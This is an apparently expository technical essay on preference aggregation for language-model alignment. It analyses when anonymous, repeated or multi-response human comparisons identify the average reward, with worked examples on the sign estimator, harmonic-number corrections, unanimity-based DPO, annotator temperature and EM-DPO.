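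One could instead assume that there are only a few types of user. Procaccia and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't contradict earlier results on identifying mixtures of ranking models, which require enough alternatives. Counting unknowns shows why more responses can help. With four responses, a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups has 7 unknowns (three reward gaps per group and the groups' relative size) but only 6 win rates. With five responses, it has 9 unknowns and 10 win rates. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but it makes one possible. The developer would still have to know the number of groups, and real users don't fall into just two.

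A more powerful assumption is that each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Small differences between responses then produce small reward gaps for every user, and the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. Suppose A and B differ only in length, with A longer, and each user's reward changes in proportion to length. If another pair differs in length by a tenth as much, every user's reward gap is also a tenth as large. The longer response in that pair wins 49.5 percent of the time in the united population and 50.7 percent in the divided one. About 20,000 labels would distinguish these rates fairly reliably.

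Comparisons between nearly identical responses can identify the average weights, which Aouad and colleagues attribute to an econometric result by Fox and colleagues. But some differences between texts can't be made small. A response either contains a slur or doesn't, and users' reactions to a slightly blunter phrase may be a poor guide to how they react to a slur. Even when differences can be made arbitrarily small, Aouad and colleagues report that the error of the best general estimators shrinks at a rate like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d the number of features. That rate is too slow to be useful for a language model, which has thousands of features.

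### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid this drawback by making an assumption about how users differ. Their sign estimator replaces the usual logistic loss with a count of the labels for which the fitted reward ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, regardless of the size of the difference. When each response has its own score and all pairs are compared equally often, this is equivalent to Kemeny's rule, a voting rule that picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

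The method recovers the ranking by average reward if users' gaps are symmetric around the average gap. For every user whose gap is some amount above the average, there must be another whose gap is the same amount below it. To see why this is enough, let t be the average gap between two responses and e a user's deviation from it. The pooled win rate is

g(t) = E[ σ(t + e) ].

When t = 0, the win rates of users with opposite deviations add up to 1, since σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1. So g(0) = 1/2. Because g increases with t, the response with the higher average reward wins more than half the time. If this holds for every pair, following the majority on each pair produces a consistent ranking, and no other ranking makes fewer mistakes.

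Any two groups of equal size satisfy the condition. For the groups with rewards (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4) for A, B and C, the sign estimator therefore ranks B first, in line with the average reward, but DPO under uniform sampling ranks A first. The condition also holds for the Gaussian mixed logit model, a standard tool in economics in which users' weights follow a normal distribution.

For general rewards, Aouad and colleagues assume that each response's rewards, taken separately, are symmetric around their mean. That isn't quite enough to ensure that the response with the higher average reward wins more often. Suppose three equal groups give A rewards of −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1, and give B rewards of 0, 1 and −1. Both sets of rewards are symmetric, and A's average is higher by 0.1. But the differences between A's and B's rewards are −0.9, −0.9 and 2.1, and A wins only 49 percent of the time. The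 deviations from the means have to be jointly symmetric, which is the condition Aouad and colleagues use for rewards built from features.

*Distributional Preference Learning* shows that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by average reward if users' deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses. The result holds because the difference between two such deviations is always symmetric. But independence is a much stronger requirement, since it means that a person's unusual fondness for one long answer doesn't help predict how they feel about another.

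Under symmetry, the developer can learn the order of the average rewards but not the size of the gaps between them. Aouad and colleagues show that when rewards are weighted sums of features that vary continuously, the sign estimator recovers the average weights up to a common positive factor. These weights are enough to determine the optimal policy under a KL budget, because rescaling all rewards doesn't change that policy. With n labels, the estimator's error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many labels. Finding the reward that makes the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general, so in practice Aouad and colleagues replace the count of mistakes with a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training.

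### Simulations with digital twins

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 "digital twins", language-model personas built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a vector of 2,880 weights to each persona's probabilities and used the average of the 200 vectors as the truth. They then drew simulated labels from the personas and trained both methods on the pooled data.

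With 200,000 labels, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was about 63 degrees for ordinary reward learning and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. Ordinary reward learning ranked roughly 13 percent of pairs differently from the true average, compared with under 8 percent for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that uses annotators' repeated answers to sort them into two, three or five groups, even though the sign estimator ignored who gave which label.

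The experiment didn't force the personas' preferences to be symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry, but it's unclear how much. The personas' probabilities of preferring a response typically differed by only about 10 percentage points, so few of them can have held views extreme enough to separate the average from the majority. When Aouad and colleagues made the personas differ more, the sign estimator's advantage grew. But they did this by multiplying every deviation from the average by the same factor, which doesn't make the population any more skewed. An error of 41 degrees is also still large.

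### Whether the data can reveal asymmetry

The divided population violates the symmetry condition. Its average gap is 0.30, but 80 percent of users are about 1.1 below that average and 20 percent are 4.3 above it. The sign estimator selects B for both populations because B wins 55 percent of the time, but B is the correct choice only for the united population.

It also fails on an example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise ordinary reward learning. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer one response by 1 unit and 30 percent prefer the other by 4 units. The second response has the higher average reward by 0.5, but the first wins 52 percent of comparisons, so both methods choose the first. Under symmetry, the majority's choice always has the higher average reward, so the assumption excludes every case in which a minority's strong preferences should outweigh a majority's weak ones. Those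 are the main cases in which people worry about the difference between the majority's choice and the response with the higher average reward.

For a single pair, anonymous data can't contradict symmetry, because a population that shares one reward function could produce any win rate. With three or more responses, a majority cycle like the one in the Condorcet paradox would contradict it, because average rewards can't form a cycle. The absence of a cycle proves little, since two responses can't form one.

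If rewards are weighted sums of known features, there is a sharper test of symmetry. Under symmetry, shrinking the difference between two responses can bring the win rate closer to 50 percent but can't move it across 50 percent. In the length example, the longer response's win rate in the divided population rises from 45 percent to 50.7 percent when the difference shrinks to a tenth of its original size, which rules out symmetry. But if rewards are weighted sums of known features, the average weights can be identified even without symmetry. A developer who isn't willing to assume this about rewards needs another kind of data, such as a second answer from the same person.

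## Several answers from the same person

Anonymous comparisons can't distinguish the united population, where everyone slightly prefers B, from the divided one, where a fifth of users strongly prefer A. If the developer knows which answers came from the same person, two answers per person are enough to tell the populations apart. In the united population, a person asked twice picks A both times with probability 0.45² ≈ 0.20. In the divided population, the probability is 0.8 × 0.315² + 0.2 × 0.99² ≈ 0.28, because 44 percent of those who pick A the first time belong to the fifth that nearly always picks it.

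Finding the average reward in general is harder than distinguishing these two populations. It can take many answers per person, and it requires knowing how each person's answers relate to one another and how noisily each person chooses.

### What repeated answers reveal

Suppose the developer asks many people about the same pair d times each. Let p be the probability that a given person chooses A, and assume for now that a person's answers are independent. The probability of any particular sequence with w choices of A is then p^w (1 − p)^(d−w). This is a polynomial in p of degree d, so its average over people depends only on the averages of p, p², …, p^d, which are the first d moments of the distribution of p. The developer can calculate these moments from the data, because the average of p^k is the probability that a randomly drawn person picks A k times in a row. But the data contain no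 other information about how p varies between people.

With τ = 1, the average reward gap is the average of log(p/(1 − p)), which isn't a polynomial. Populations can therefore share their first d moments and still have different average gaps. For example, add a third population in which half the people choose A 18 percent of the time and the other half 72 percent of the time:

| Population | A once | A twice in a row | A three times in a row | Average gap |
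|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Divided | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.22 | +0.30 |
| Two equal camps | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.19 | −0.29 |

The last two rows have exactly the same distribution of two answers per person, although A has the higher average reward in one and B in the other. A third answer from each person distinguishes these two populations, but other populations match on three answers and differ on the fourth. No fixed number of answers is enough for every population.

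### Averaging the estimated gaps

The number of answers needed from each person depends on how small a difference in average reward the developer wants to detect. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) analyzes this for ranking language models, and the same mathematics applies to responses. Aiyer and Shao assume that each user gives each model a reward between 0 and 1 on each task, and that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same known temperature. Rewards can otherwise vary between users and tasks in any way. The developer repeatedly draws a user, a task and a pair of models, and asks that user to compare the pair d times. They ask how large d must be for some finite number of users to give the right ranking with high probability, whenever the average rewards of every two models differ by at least Δ.

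The obvious method estimates each person's reward gap from their own answers and averages the estimates. If someone picks A in W of d answers, the estimated gap is τ log(W/(d − W)). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the method replaces estimates above 1 with 1 and estimates below −1 with −1.

This clipping biases the average. When τ = 1 and a person's true gap is 1, the method cuts back every overestimate but keeps the underestimates. With ten answers per person, the average estimate is 0.74 for a true gap of 1 and −0.43 for a true gap of −0.5. Suppose 34.7 percent of people have a gap of 1 and 65.3 percent have a gap of −0.5. A's average reward is then higher by 0.02, but the average estimate is −0.02, so the method ranks A lower. Asking more people would only make the developer more confident in this wrong ranking.

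For people at the edge of the range, the bias shrinks only as 1/√d. Aiyer and Shao show that this method therefore needs on the order of 1/Δ² answers per person to detect a difference of Δ, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many answers.

### The harmonic correction

Without clipping, anyone who always gives the same answer has an infinite estimated gap. The remedy is to replace the logarithm with a difference of harmonic numbers,

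τ (H_W − H_{d−W}), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

With τ = 1, someone who picks A in 7 of 10 answers gets an estimate of 0.76 instead of log(7/3) ≈ 0.85, and someone who picks A every time gets 2.93 instead of infinity. This may look arbitrary, but the expected value of the estimate is

τ Σ_{k=1}^{d} ( p^k − (1 − p)^k ) / k.

If the sum continued forever, it would equal τ log(p/(1 − p)), the person's true gap. The only bias therefore comes from the missing terms after the d-th, which shrink exponentially, at least as fast as σ(1/τ)^d. In the example with ten answers, the average estimate is now +0.018, close to the true 0.02.

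The number of answers per person now needs to grow only in proportion to log(1/Δ). With τ = 1, detecting a difference a tenth as large takes about seven more answers per person, whereas the clipped average would need a hundred times as many. The number of people still has to grow roughly as 1/Δ², because averages over people also have sampling error.

The exponential rate can be slow if some people are almost certain of their choices. These are the expected estimates for the united and divided populations:

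| Answers per person | United | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 20 | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| 100 | −0.20 | +0.25 |
| Unlimited | −0.20 | +0.30 |

With one or two answers per person, the expected estimate is proportional to 2p − 1, so the method ranks A and B by their pooled win rate, as it would with anonymous data. In the divided population, the estimate favours A only with about 14 or more answers per person. The people who move the estimate towards A choose it 99 percent of the time, so each extra term in their sum is only slightly smaller than the one before.

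Aiyer and Shao also show that a lookup table can correct the clipped estimates. With d answers, there are at most d + 1 possible estimates. The table replaces each with a new value so that the average result is within Δ/8 of the truth for every possible gap. This also takes on the order of log(1/Δ) answers per person, but the table may contain very large values, in which case the guarantee requires more people.

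### How many answers any method needs

No method can improve on the logarithm. Since d answers reveal only d moments, everything depends on how closely a polynomial of degree d can follow the log-odds curve. If even the best polynomial misses the curve by E somewhere, one can construct two populations with the same first d moments and with average gaps of at least E in opposite directions. Aiyer and Shao prove that

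E ≥ 2τ r^k / k, with r = tanh(1/(4τ)),

where k is the first odd number above d. This bound falls exponentially with d, so the number of answers must grow at least in proportion to log(1/Δ).

The formula also shows that a developer gains little from repeated answers if everyone's choices are fairly noisy, and much more if some people are nearly certain. With τ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, nobody chooses either response more than 73 percent of the time. The log-odds curve is almost straight over that range, so single answers can mislead about two responses only if their average rewards differ by less than about 0.02. With τ = 0.2, a person can choose one response 99.3 percent of the time, and single answers can't settle the ranking when the averages differ by 0.08.

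### Asking a random number of times

Most people don't need to answer many times. The probability that A wins a person's first k comparisons is p^k, which appears in the k-th term of the sum, so one could keep asking until the person changes their answer. With τ = 1, someone who picks A three times and then B would score 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83. A run of Bs would be scored the same way, but with a negative sign. These scores average exactly to the person's true gap. But a person who chooses A 99 percent of the time would have to answer about 100 questions on average before the run ended.

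Aiyer and Shao avoid needing many answers from every person by drawing a random number K for each person and using only the first K answers. They divide the k-th term of the score by the probability that K is at least k, which gives extra weight to the few people who answer many times and so makes up for those who stopped early. In simulation, this technique is called Russian roulette. The maximum of K is of order log(1/Δ), but its average stays below a constant however small Δ is. With τ = 1 and the settings in their experiments, that constant is about 2.3.

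To set the maximum number of questions, the developer must decide in advance how small a difference to detect. A version without a maximum avoids this and also requires a constant number of questions on average, but an unlucky participant might have to answer the same question a very large number of times.

### Tests with simulated people

In the first experiment, Aiyer and Shao simulated five models with fixed average rewards, the closest two of which differed by 0.015. At one extreme, everyone agreed about those two models. At the other, 34 percent of people preferred one by 1 and 66 percent preferred the other by 0.49. The clipped average needed sharply more answers as disagreement grew, while disagreement had little effect on the other three methods. A second experiment reduced the smallest difference from 0.06 to 0.002. The clipped average again needed far more answers, and the average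 number under the random method stayed between 1 and 2.24.

A third experiment used about 140,000 votes from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The researchers divided the prompts into 30 groups, estimated how each model performed in each group, and rescaled the results so that neighbouring models differed by 0.005 on average. They then changed the groups' shares by up to a factor of five in the way that would hurt the clipped average most, without changing any model's average reward. The ranking of the methods was the same.

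These experiments simulated all the repeated answers, with independent choices and a known temperature of 1. The differences were also tiny. If everyone shared a gap of 0.005, the better model would win 50.1 percent of the time, so few people would care about getting that ranking right. The experiments confirm the theory but don't show that real annotators would supply the answers it requires.

### Whether repeated answers are independent

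People remember what they said a minute ago and may repeat it to be consistent. Suppose the population is united, but 29.5 percent of people simply repeat their first answer. The probability of choosing A twice is then

0.295 × 0.45 + 0.705 × 0.2025 ≈ 0.28,

the same as in the divided population, and the other combinations of two answers match too. The developer would mistake memory for disagreement.

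Collecting more answers from each person may not reveal the mistake. If the same people always repeat their first answer, the data look exactly like those from a population in which 13 percent always choose A, 16 percent always choose B and the rest choose A 45 percent of the time. The first two groups appear to have infinite reward gaps, so the average gap is undefined, although everyone's true gap is −0.20.

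Asking the same person several times averages out only the errors that vary from one answer to the next. A person who misreads a response may misread it the same way each time, and someone who can't check a mathematical proof will probably be fooled by it twice. Repeated errors like these look like part of the person's reward.

Developers could wait a week before asking again, swap the order of the responses or hide the repeated question among others. These measures make memory less likely to affect the second answer, but after a longer delay the person may really have changed their mind. Repeated answers are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena's dataset of January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user on average, and a user's votes may all be on different pairs.

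### Estimating disagreement from pairs of answers

Shirali and colleagues use linked answers without asking anyone the same question twice. Their first method corrects DPO's loss for the variance V of the reward gap across users, which anonymous data can't reveal. The data consist of pairs of answers, each pair from one person, usually about two different prompts. A network learns the probability J of each combination of answers and then predicts what would happen if both questions were the same. Let J₁ be the predicted probability that a person picks A twice, and J₂ the probability that they pick A and then B. Then

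J₁ + J₂ = E[p] and J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² = Var(p).

Dividing Var(p) by the square of the link function's slope at the average gap gives an estimate of V. The corrected loss uses this estimate to predict the pooled win rate as

σ(h) + (α/2) σ″(h) V,

where h is the reward gap that the policy implies and α sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has α = 0, and the theory suggests α = 1.

This method avoids the problem of people remembering their answers, but it relies on the network to predict responses to a repeated question, which the network has never observed. It is also an approximation that can be inaccurate when people feel strongly, because the link function compresses strong preferences here too. In the divided population, Var(p) is 0.073, which gives an estimated V of 1.2 using the true average gap, while the true V is 4.6.

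In this example, the correction makes the policy worse. With α = 1, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, training on the corrected loss from the reference policy would give A a probability of 0.43, compared with 0.45 under DPO and an optimum of 0.57. A method that uses only two moments can't avoid this, because the two equal camps produce the same pairs of answers as this example, and for them the optimal probability is 0.43. The corrected loss also has minima at probabilities of about 0.09 and 0.93, so minimizing it doesn't give a unique policy even when J₁ and J₂ are known exactly.

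The correction did help in a small simulation by Shirali and colleagues. The simulation had 40 prompts, 40 possible responses to each, and three equally common types of user with different ideal responses. The average reward was highest at the ideals of the two outer types, but DPO favoured the compromise between them. With α = 1, the corrected policy favoured the outer responses, and a larger α brought it closer to the optimal policy. Larger values may help because they make up for an underestimated V. In the divided population, however, α = 2 would lower the probability of A further, to about 0.37.

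### Using only unanimous verdicts

A second method gives an exact answer if the developer can get more data. Suppose the population consists of N equally common types, the developer knows everyone's type, and one person of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all N people agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model with τ = 1, each person's odds of choosing A are e raised to their reward gap, so

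P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(g₁) × e^(g₂) × … × e^(g_N) = e^(N × average gap).

The log-odds of A among the unanimous verdicts are therefore N times the average gap. The developer can run DPO on these verdicts, multiplying the implied reward gap by N. With enough data, this produces the optimal policy for the average reward.

The divided population can be described as five equally common types, four with a gap of −0.78 and one with a gap of 4.60. A wins 82 percent of the unanimous verdicts, which gives log-odds of 1.49, five times the average gap of 0.30. In the united population, A wins 27 percent of unanimous verdicts. But the five types agree only 1.2 percent of the time, so each usable verdict takes more than 400 individual labels.

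Shirali and colleagues prove that any loss of this kind has to discard disagreements. The theorem covers losses that depend on a pair of responses only through the trained policy and the reference policy, and it requires more than three types of user. Disagreements reveal little about how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose one person is almost certain to choose A and another is almost certain to choose B. They will disagree nearly every time, regardless of who feels more strongly. The relative strength of their preferences shows only in the rare cases where one of them makes a surprising choice and they agree.

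The proof makes this precise by looking at the direction in which a given split vote would push the policy's implied reward gap. For the loss to be right about every population, the pushes from all possible votes must cancel when that gap equals the true average. Take a split vote and consider populations in which two people are undecided, while everyone else is almost certain to vote as they just did, with strengths that cancel. Only four combinations of votes then have an appreciable probability. If p₁ and p₂ are the two undecided people's chances of choosing A, the condition reduces to

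push × (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = 0.

This has to hold for all values of p₁ and p₂, so the push must be zero. The argument needs at least four people because it requires two who are undecided and one firm supporter of each response.

Disagreements become useful again if the developer does not train the policy directly on votes. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabelling the data with the average and then running DPO. This uses every label but requires training and storing several reward models.

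### The experiments with Llama-3-8B

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method in their Llama-3-8B experiment, where three simulated types of user prefer texts of different lengths. For ordinary training, one random type labelled each of 160,800 pairs. For the new method, all three types labelled each pair over and over until they agreed. They measured how often the trained model ranked two responses in the same order as the average reward, on 17,104 test pairs:

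| | Ordinary training | Unanimity method | Gain in individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 points |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 points |

The new method did better in all five runs for both kinds of training. But the comparison favors it, because each unanimous label required at least three simulated votes and often many more. Given the same number of votes, ordinary training would have had far more pairs to learn from. DPO still disagreed with the average reward on 28 percent of test pairs, although its loss was now correct in theory. The test didn't measure how close the policies' probabilities were to the optimal ones.

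### People who choose with different amounts of noise

All of these methods assume that every user has the same temperature. If temperatures differ, even unlimited answers from every user don't determine the average reward, because they determine only the ratio r_u/τ_u of each user u's reward to their temperature.

In the divided population, the average depends heavily on the 20 percent who nearly always choose A. Suppose their temperature might differ from 1, while everyone else's is known to be 1:

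| Temperature of the 20% | Their reward gap | Average gap | Optimal π(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.19 | +1.22 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 4.60 | +0.30 | 0.57 |
| 0.68 | 3.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | −0.53 | 0.37 |

All four rows predict the same answers however many times the developer asks. In the last row, the 20 percent are consistent because they choose carefully, and they have less at stake than the people who prefer B. A method that assumed τ = 1 would still converge to an average gap of 0.30 and rank A first.

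A KL budget helps when everyone shares a temperature, but it doesn't determine how much one person's rewards should count relative to another's, which is the problem here.

Some conclusions hold for all temperatures. For example, if everyone prefers A to B, A has the higher average reward. Unlimited linked answers can also sometimes rule out a response that everyone finds tolerable. One example is the two equally large groups whose choices at τ = 1 imply rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4) for A, B and C. Both groups rank C second, but no pair of temperatures gives it the highest average reward. A is best if the first group's temperature is more than 1.2 times the second's, and B is best if it is less than 1.2 times the second's.

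### Putting people on a common scale

Choosing between A and B here means comparing how much the choice matters to different people. Economists have argued about such comparisons since the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins claimed that no observation of behaviour could settle them. The Bradley-Terry model uses a new kind of observation, how often each person's choices are inconsistent, but this settles the comparison only if the same rate of inconsistency reflects the same strength of preference in everyone.

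In place of evidence, a developer can adopt a convention that makes people's rewards comparable. The convention can decide the outcome. In the example with two groups, three reasonable ones give three different results:

| Convention | Average gap of A over B | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Same temperature for both groups | −0.50 | B |
| Same distance between best and worst response | 0 | A and B tie |
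| Same standard deviation of rewards | +0.07 | A |

Standard methods implicitly give everyone the same temperature, so people who answer more consistently count for more. A tired annotator, or one reading in a second language, makes more mistakes and so appears to have weaker preferences.

Giving everyone the same distance between their best and worst response keeps careless answers from reducing a person's influence, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. With only two responses, each person's gap becomes +1 or −1, so the average follows the majority, and the strength of the 20 percent's preferences no longer counts. The result also depends on which responses are listed, because adding one that a single group finds appalling shrinks all of that group's gaps between the other responses.

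The standard deviation is less sensitive to a single extreme response. Scaling by it still assumes equal stakes, and the result depends on how many responses of each kind are on the list. Adding several paraphrases of C would change each group's standard deviation and could change which response comes first. Scaling each person's rewards over many prompts instead of one would let some prompts matter more to that person than others, but everyone would still have the same total stake.

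If rewards are weighted sums of known scores, one can require each person's weights to sum to one, as Shen and colleagues do. Suppose one person's ratios of weight to temperature are 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and another's are 1.5 and 0.5. Both then get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the whole difference between them is treated as noise. If they were instead assumed to share a temperature, it would all be treated as a difference in how much they care. Shen and colleagues test their method's uncertainty estimates on the weights divided by the temperature, which the choices do determine. In simulations that followed their assumptions, 90 percent intervals for these ratios contained the true values 89 percent of the time, even with 10 or 25 comparisons.

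Another option is to measure everyone's rewards against the same good, such as money. Suppose a payment of 10 dollars shifts the log-odds of the first group's choices by 1 and those of the second group's by 2. The first group would then pay 50 dollars to get A instead of B, and the second would pay 30 dollars to get B instead of A. Temperature cancels from these amounts because it affects the response to money and the response to quality equally. By this measure, A is better by 10 dollars on average. However, a dollar matters less to the rich, so their preferences would count for more. Time has the same problem, since some people have more of it to spare.

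### Separating scale from taste

Linked answers let a developer separate some differences in preference from differences in noise. If one person's standardised rewards are (2, 1, 0) and another's are (2, 0, 1), their preferences differ. If the second person's are instead (4, 2, 0), that person may want the same things and choose more carefully, or may care twice as much. With only two responses, each person has a single reward gap, so among people who prefer the same response, differences in preference can't be separated from differences in noise.

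*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) deals with a similar problem for movement paths. Someone who wanders towards a shop may want the same thing as someone who walks straight there, but a method that assumes everyone has the same temperature can put them in different preference groups. Zhu, Fang and Zheng's model combines several reward functions with several temperatures, and it doesn't require labels showing which combination each path belongs to. They prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently long paths determine the rewards, the temperatures and the share of each combination. When they applied the model to 140 migration paths from 79 white storks, a standard model-selection criterion favoured four reward functions and three temperatures.

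The proof requires centred and normalised rewards, a convention of the kind described above. Without this convention, a model with a single temperature and rewards of different sizes would reproduce the same paths. We can therefore tell from the data that two storks share a destination and that one flies more erratically, but not whether the erratic one is worse at choosing or has less to gain from getting there.

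Researchers who study consumer choice call the two components scale and taste. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) gives each consumer a scale factor that multiplies all their tastes, and also lets each taste vary separately. Hess and Rose objected in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* (2012) that such models are different ways of writing the same thing. In their view, an improved fit comes from a more flexible distribution of tastes and isn't evidence of differences in scale.

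A developer can learn more from an experiment than from a model if the experiment changes the noise without changing the tastes. For instance, the developer could randomly assign some annotators to work quickly and others to take their time. Random assignment makes the distribution of tastes the same in both groups, so a systematic difference in consistency would have to come from the working conditions. That difference would show how much haste adds to the noise on average, but not whether a particular annotator who remains inconsistent with plenty of time is careless or indifferent.

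## Rankings, abstentions and response times

As an alternative to repeating questions, a developer can learn more from each answer by offering three responses instead of two, letting people decline to choose, or recording how long they take.

### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask when choices reveal how preferences are distributed across users. In their model, each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights w differ between users. With τ = 1, a user picks response y from a set with probability

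e^(w·ψ(y)) / Σ_z e^(w·ψ(z)),

where ψ(y) lists the features of y and the sum covers every response in the set. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

One binary choice per user doesn't determine the distribution of w. Suppose half of the users have weights w and the other half have −w. Since σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1, users split 50:50 on every pair, whatever w is, just as they would if they were all indifferent.

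Groups of unequal size can hide in the same way. Let length be the only feature, with a value of 1 for a long response, 0 for a medium one and −1 for a short one. Here are two populations with two types of user each:

| Population | Long beats medium | Long beats short | Choice among long, medium and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed: 70% have weight 2, 30% have weight −2 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61, 0.12, 0.27 |
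| Partly indifferent: 40% have weight 2, 60% have weight 0 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.21 |

No comparison of two responses can distinguish these populations, because a user with weight 2 and a user with weight −2 together produce the same win rates as two indifferent users. But a choice among all three responses distinguishes them easily, because indifferent users pick the medium response a third of the time and hardly anyone in the opposed population does.

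Opposite preferences cancel with two responses because the logistic curve is symmetric around 50 percent. With three responses, an indifferent user picks the long one 33 percent of the time. A weight of 2 raises this by 53 percentage points and a weight of −2 lowers it by only 32, so the two no longer cancel. In general, if a user values one response u units more than two equally good alternatives, the probability of choosing it is

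e^u / (e^u + 2) ≈ 1/3 + 2u/9 + u²/27

for small u, while σ(u) ≈ 1/2 + u/4 has no squared term. The average of u² across users therefore affects choices among three responses, and it shows how much users differ. Higher terms reveal further moments of the distribution.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved the general result for models of consumer choice, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to alignment. One choice per user from a set of at least three responses determines the whole distribution of weights if:

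- the features of each response vary continuously in a region that includes zero;
- the responses that users see don't depend on their weights;
- the moments of the distribution don't grow too quickly, which excludes some heavy-tailed distributions.

Users only have to name their favourite, though a full ranking gives more information. The second condition would probably fail on a chat website where users write their own prompts, because a programmer's prompts and tastes both differ from a poet's. The result also assumes a common temperature, as do the methods based on repeated answers.

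A developer who wants to maximise average reward may not need the third response. The average weight is 0.8 in both populations, so both have the same optimal policy, (0.61, 0.27, 0.12), when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. When rewards are weighted sums of continuously varying features, binary comparisons are enough to determine the average weights. The distribution of weights matters for other goals, such as giving each type of user a separate model or protecting the group that a shared model serves worst.

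Without the assumption about features, even full rankings do not determine the average reward. Suppose 1 percent of users prefer A to both B and C, by either 10 units or 100. The average gap is 0.9 units larger in the second case, but the share of users who choose A is larger by only about one in a million, and a tiny change in the other users' preferences could cancel that difference.

### Training a policy for each type

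Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a training method, EM-DPO, for a population with a finite number of types. It starts with one policy per type and alternates between two steps, following a standard statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, given the annotator's answers and the current policies.
2. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities, and retrain its policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's answers by the probability that they belong to that type.

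Suppose there are two equally common types, and an annotator makes three choices, each with probability 0.73 under the first type's policy and 0.27 under the second's. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 0.73³ / (0.73³ + 0.27³) ≈ 0.95. With only one such choice, it would be 0.73. When the data don't determine the types, EM-DPO still returns a set of policies, but the result depends on where training starts.

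Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into one by minimising the largest regret of any type, where a type's regret is the reward it loses compared with its own optimal policy. Unlike the max-min rule for raw rewards, this rule doesn't depend on each type's unknown constant, but it still requires rewards on a common scale.

They tested the three-response theory on simulated users with three personalities, expressed as weights on five traits. Two personalities were exact opposites, and each user made one choice among two or three phrases. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, after training, ranked phrases correctly for each personality:

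| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third phrase helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but EM-DPO still performed far worse than was possible with known types. Some of the gain may also have occurred because choosing one phrase over two others gives more information than choosing it over one. The phrases scored only −1, 0 or 1 on a trait, so the experiment didn't satisfy the theorem's condition on continuous features. The validation procedure also selected four types, although there were three personalities.

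A second experiment simulated 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 binary questions based on opinion polls. Here, linked answers could separate the types without a third response. EM-DPO produced larger reward margins between chosen and rejected answers than a single policy did, but its average accuracy across countries was almost the same (73.5 percent versus 73.0 percent). The larger margins may just mean that its policies were more extreme. The combined policy lowered the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73. However, the regret calculation assumes that the fitted policies correctly represent what each type wants.

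### What pooled data hide about subgroups

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that pooled comparisons can't reveal both the sizes of conflicting subgroups and what each one wants. The opposed population and the partly indifferent population support this claim. Each has two subgroups, and the same win rates fit both populations, so a Bayesian's choice between them would depend on prior beliefs even with unlimited data.

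Conflict alone isn't enough to cause the problem. In the length example, pooled binary choices determine the share of users with weight w minus the share with weight −w. For the opposed population this difference is 40 percentage points, and the other 60 percent of users could be indifferent or could cancel each other out. If the smaller group's weight were −1 instead of −2, the differences would be 70 and 30 points, which account for everyone, so the data would determine both groups. In practice, the smaller group's weight must be well away from −2 for the data to determine the groups. If it were −1.9, the partly indifferent population would still match every win rate to within about a third of a percentage point.

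This reasoning relies on continuous features. The answer is less clear if each subgroup can have any reward for each response. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) describes the identifiability of Bradley-Terry mixtures as not fully understood.

The position paper's claim about identification depends on the data being anonymous. If the developer asks the same person to compare two different long-short pairs, the person favours the same length both times with probability 0.96 in the opposed population and 0.69 in the partly indifferent one. Linked answers therefore distinguish the populations without anyone stating their group.

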